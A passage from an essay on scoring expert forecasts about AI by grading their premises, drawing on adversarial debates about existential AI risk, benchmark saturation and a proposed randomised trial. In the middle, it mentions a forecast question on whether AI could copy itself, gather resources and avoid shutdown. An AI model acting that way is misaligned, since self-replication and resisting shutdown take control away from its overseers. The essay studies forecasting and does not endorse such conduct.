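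Organisers should also look for premises that people disagree about even when they give the same forecast. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some panellists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without more staff. A premise about revenue would distinguish the two groups. Because experts break problems down differently, a shared list of premises will miss some of what matters to each. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters borrow someone else's breakdown of a question and fill in their own probabilities.

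### How little the near future settled

The hardest test of this approach was a debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the debate and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31.

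By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic's estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Debates between academics have less clear results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

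Participants and organisers in the AI debate proposed about 250 short-term questions that might explain the disagreement, and forecast the answers to the most promising ones. Any single question resolving by 2030 explained only about 5–10% of the disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

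Some popular topics did worse. The question of whether US economic growth would average more than 4% had no value for the median person on either side. Another question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median worried participant 10%, and neither expected it to change their view of the risk much. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore do little to settle their dispute, even if it meets the question's terms.

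Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. People may also interpret the same question differently. If it asks about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried participant may picture an AI that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a technicality.

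The study did not measure how learning several answers together would change anyone's mind. Even if ten questions each explained 5% of the disagreement, with no overlap, about half of it would remain. Early grading can therefore show whom to trust about AI over the next few years, but a perfect record on questions for 2030 should increase trust in either side's views about 2100 only slightly.

### Difficulties particular to AI

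People can seem to agree or disagree about general AI depending on how it is defined. In the same debate, both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. An expert should forecast a measurable outcome and say separately what it would prove.

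The economist's 40% needs such a note. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the index's projects are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

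Benchmarks can become too easy before a premise is due to be graded. The index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so graders may learn nothing from a premise about its level in 2029. But its second scale, which compares agents' work in pairs and sets human professionals at 1,000 points, has no upper limit. Some tests also change their questions, so the expert should name the version and a harder substitute in advance.

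Some important premises will go unmarked because the data needed to check them is private. Organisers could ask a trusted outsider to inspect a company's figures and report only whether the premise came true. Otherwise they should publish the number of unmarked premises, because an expert whose premises nobody can check has not earned a good record.

**Forecasts can change what they predict.** Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the debate, three of them because policymakers had begun to respond to the risk. If warnings lead to rules that prevent a disaster, the forecasters who gave the warnings will look wrong. They can protect themselves by giving one forecast that assumes such rules and one that assumes none, though only one will ever get a score. Optimistic forecasts can also attract the investment that makes them come true, so an expert who relies on spending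 should list it as a premise.

### More forecasts and fewer words

This procedure takes time that experts could spend on more forecasts, since an expert could make six ten-minute forecasts in the hour it takes to write one careful record. In Karvetski and colleagues' comparison, past accuracy was also a better guide to forecasters' skill than their rationales were. Software can now write and settle thousands of questions, so a panel could build track records quickly.

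This case is convincing for next year's benchmark scores. It is weaker for one-time events decades from now, where experts have no track record on similar questions. The economist also wouldn't have learned from five more forecasts without reasons that weak AI judges were no obstacle.

Rushed answers may be a particular problem for forecasts that depend on a premise. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two AI incidents with rising death tolls, first as a ten-minute forecast and later as a one-hour forecast. After such incidents, the median worried participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 37% in the ten-minute forecast but 17% in the one-hour forecast. The sceptics' figure rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. The organisers also made the question more rigorous between the two forecasts, so the extra time may not explain the whole change. A sensible compromise is to ask for only probabilities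 on most questions and a full record on one or two per survey.

### The missing trial

A randomised trial could test whether experts forecast better after seeing their premises graded. For six months, every participant would write the same kind of record. The organisers would then randomly divide the participants into two groups. One group would learn only how its dates and probabilities turned out, while the other would also receive the marks on its premises. After a year, both groups would forecast at least 30 new questions that resolve within nine months, and the organisers would compare their accuracy.

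The organisers should send both groups the same figures but give grades to only one. An expert who learns that her premise about the Remote Labor Index failed also learns that the score is now 16.1%, and that figure could improve her next forecast even if she learns nothing from the grade. Participants should not see the other group's feedback. Half of the new questions should cover unfamiliar subjects, because the benefits of calibration training did not carry over to new material.

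The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 requires about 390 people per group. If experts' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, such a difference would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.19, a small improvement but worth the effort of giving feedback. A panel of 339, the size of LEAP's, split in two could detect a difference of about d = 0.3. If the true difference were d = 0.2, the chance of a significant result would be only 45%.

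Organisers would need fewer people if they adjusted for each person's accuracy before the trial. If earlier and later accuracy have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r². With the correlation of 0.70 that Karvetski and colleagues found between seasons, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2, and a panel of 339 could detect about 0.22. But that correlation comes from a tournament with many resolved questions. To get close to it, the trial's first six months would need to include dozens of short questions that people answer with a number and no reasons.
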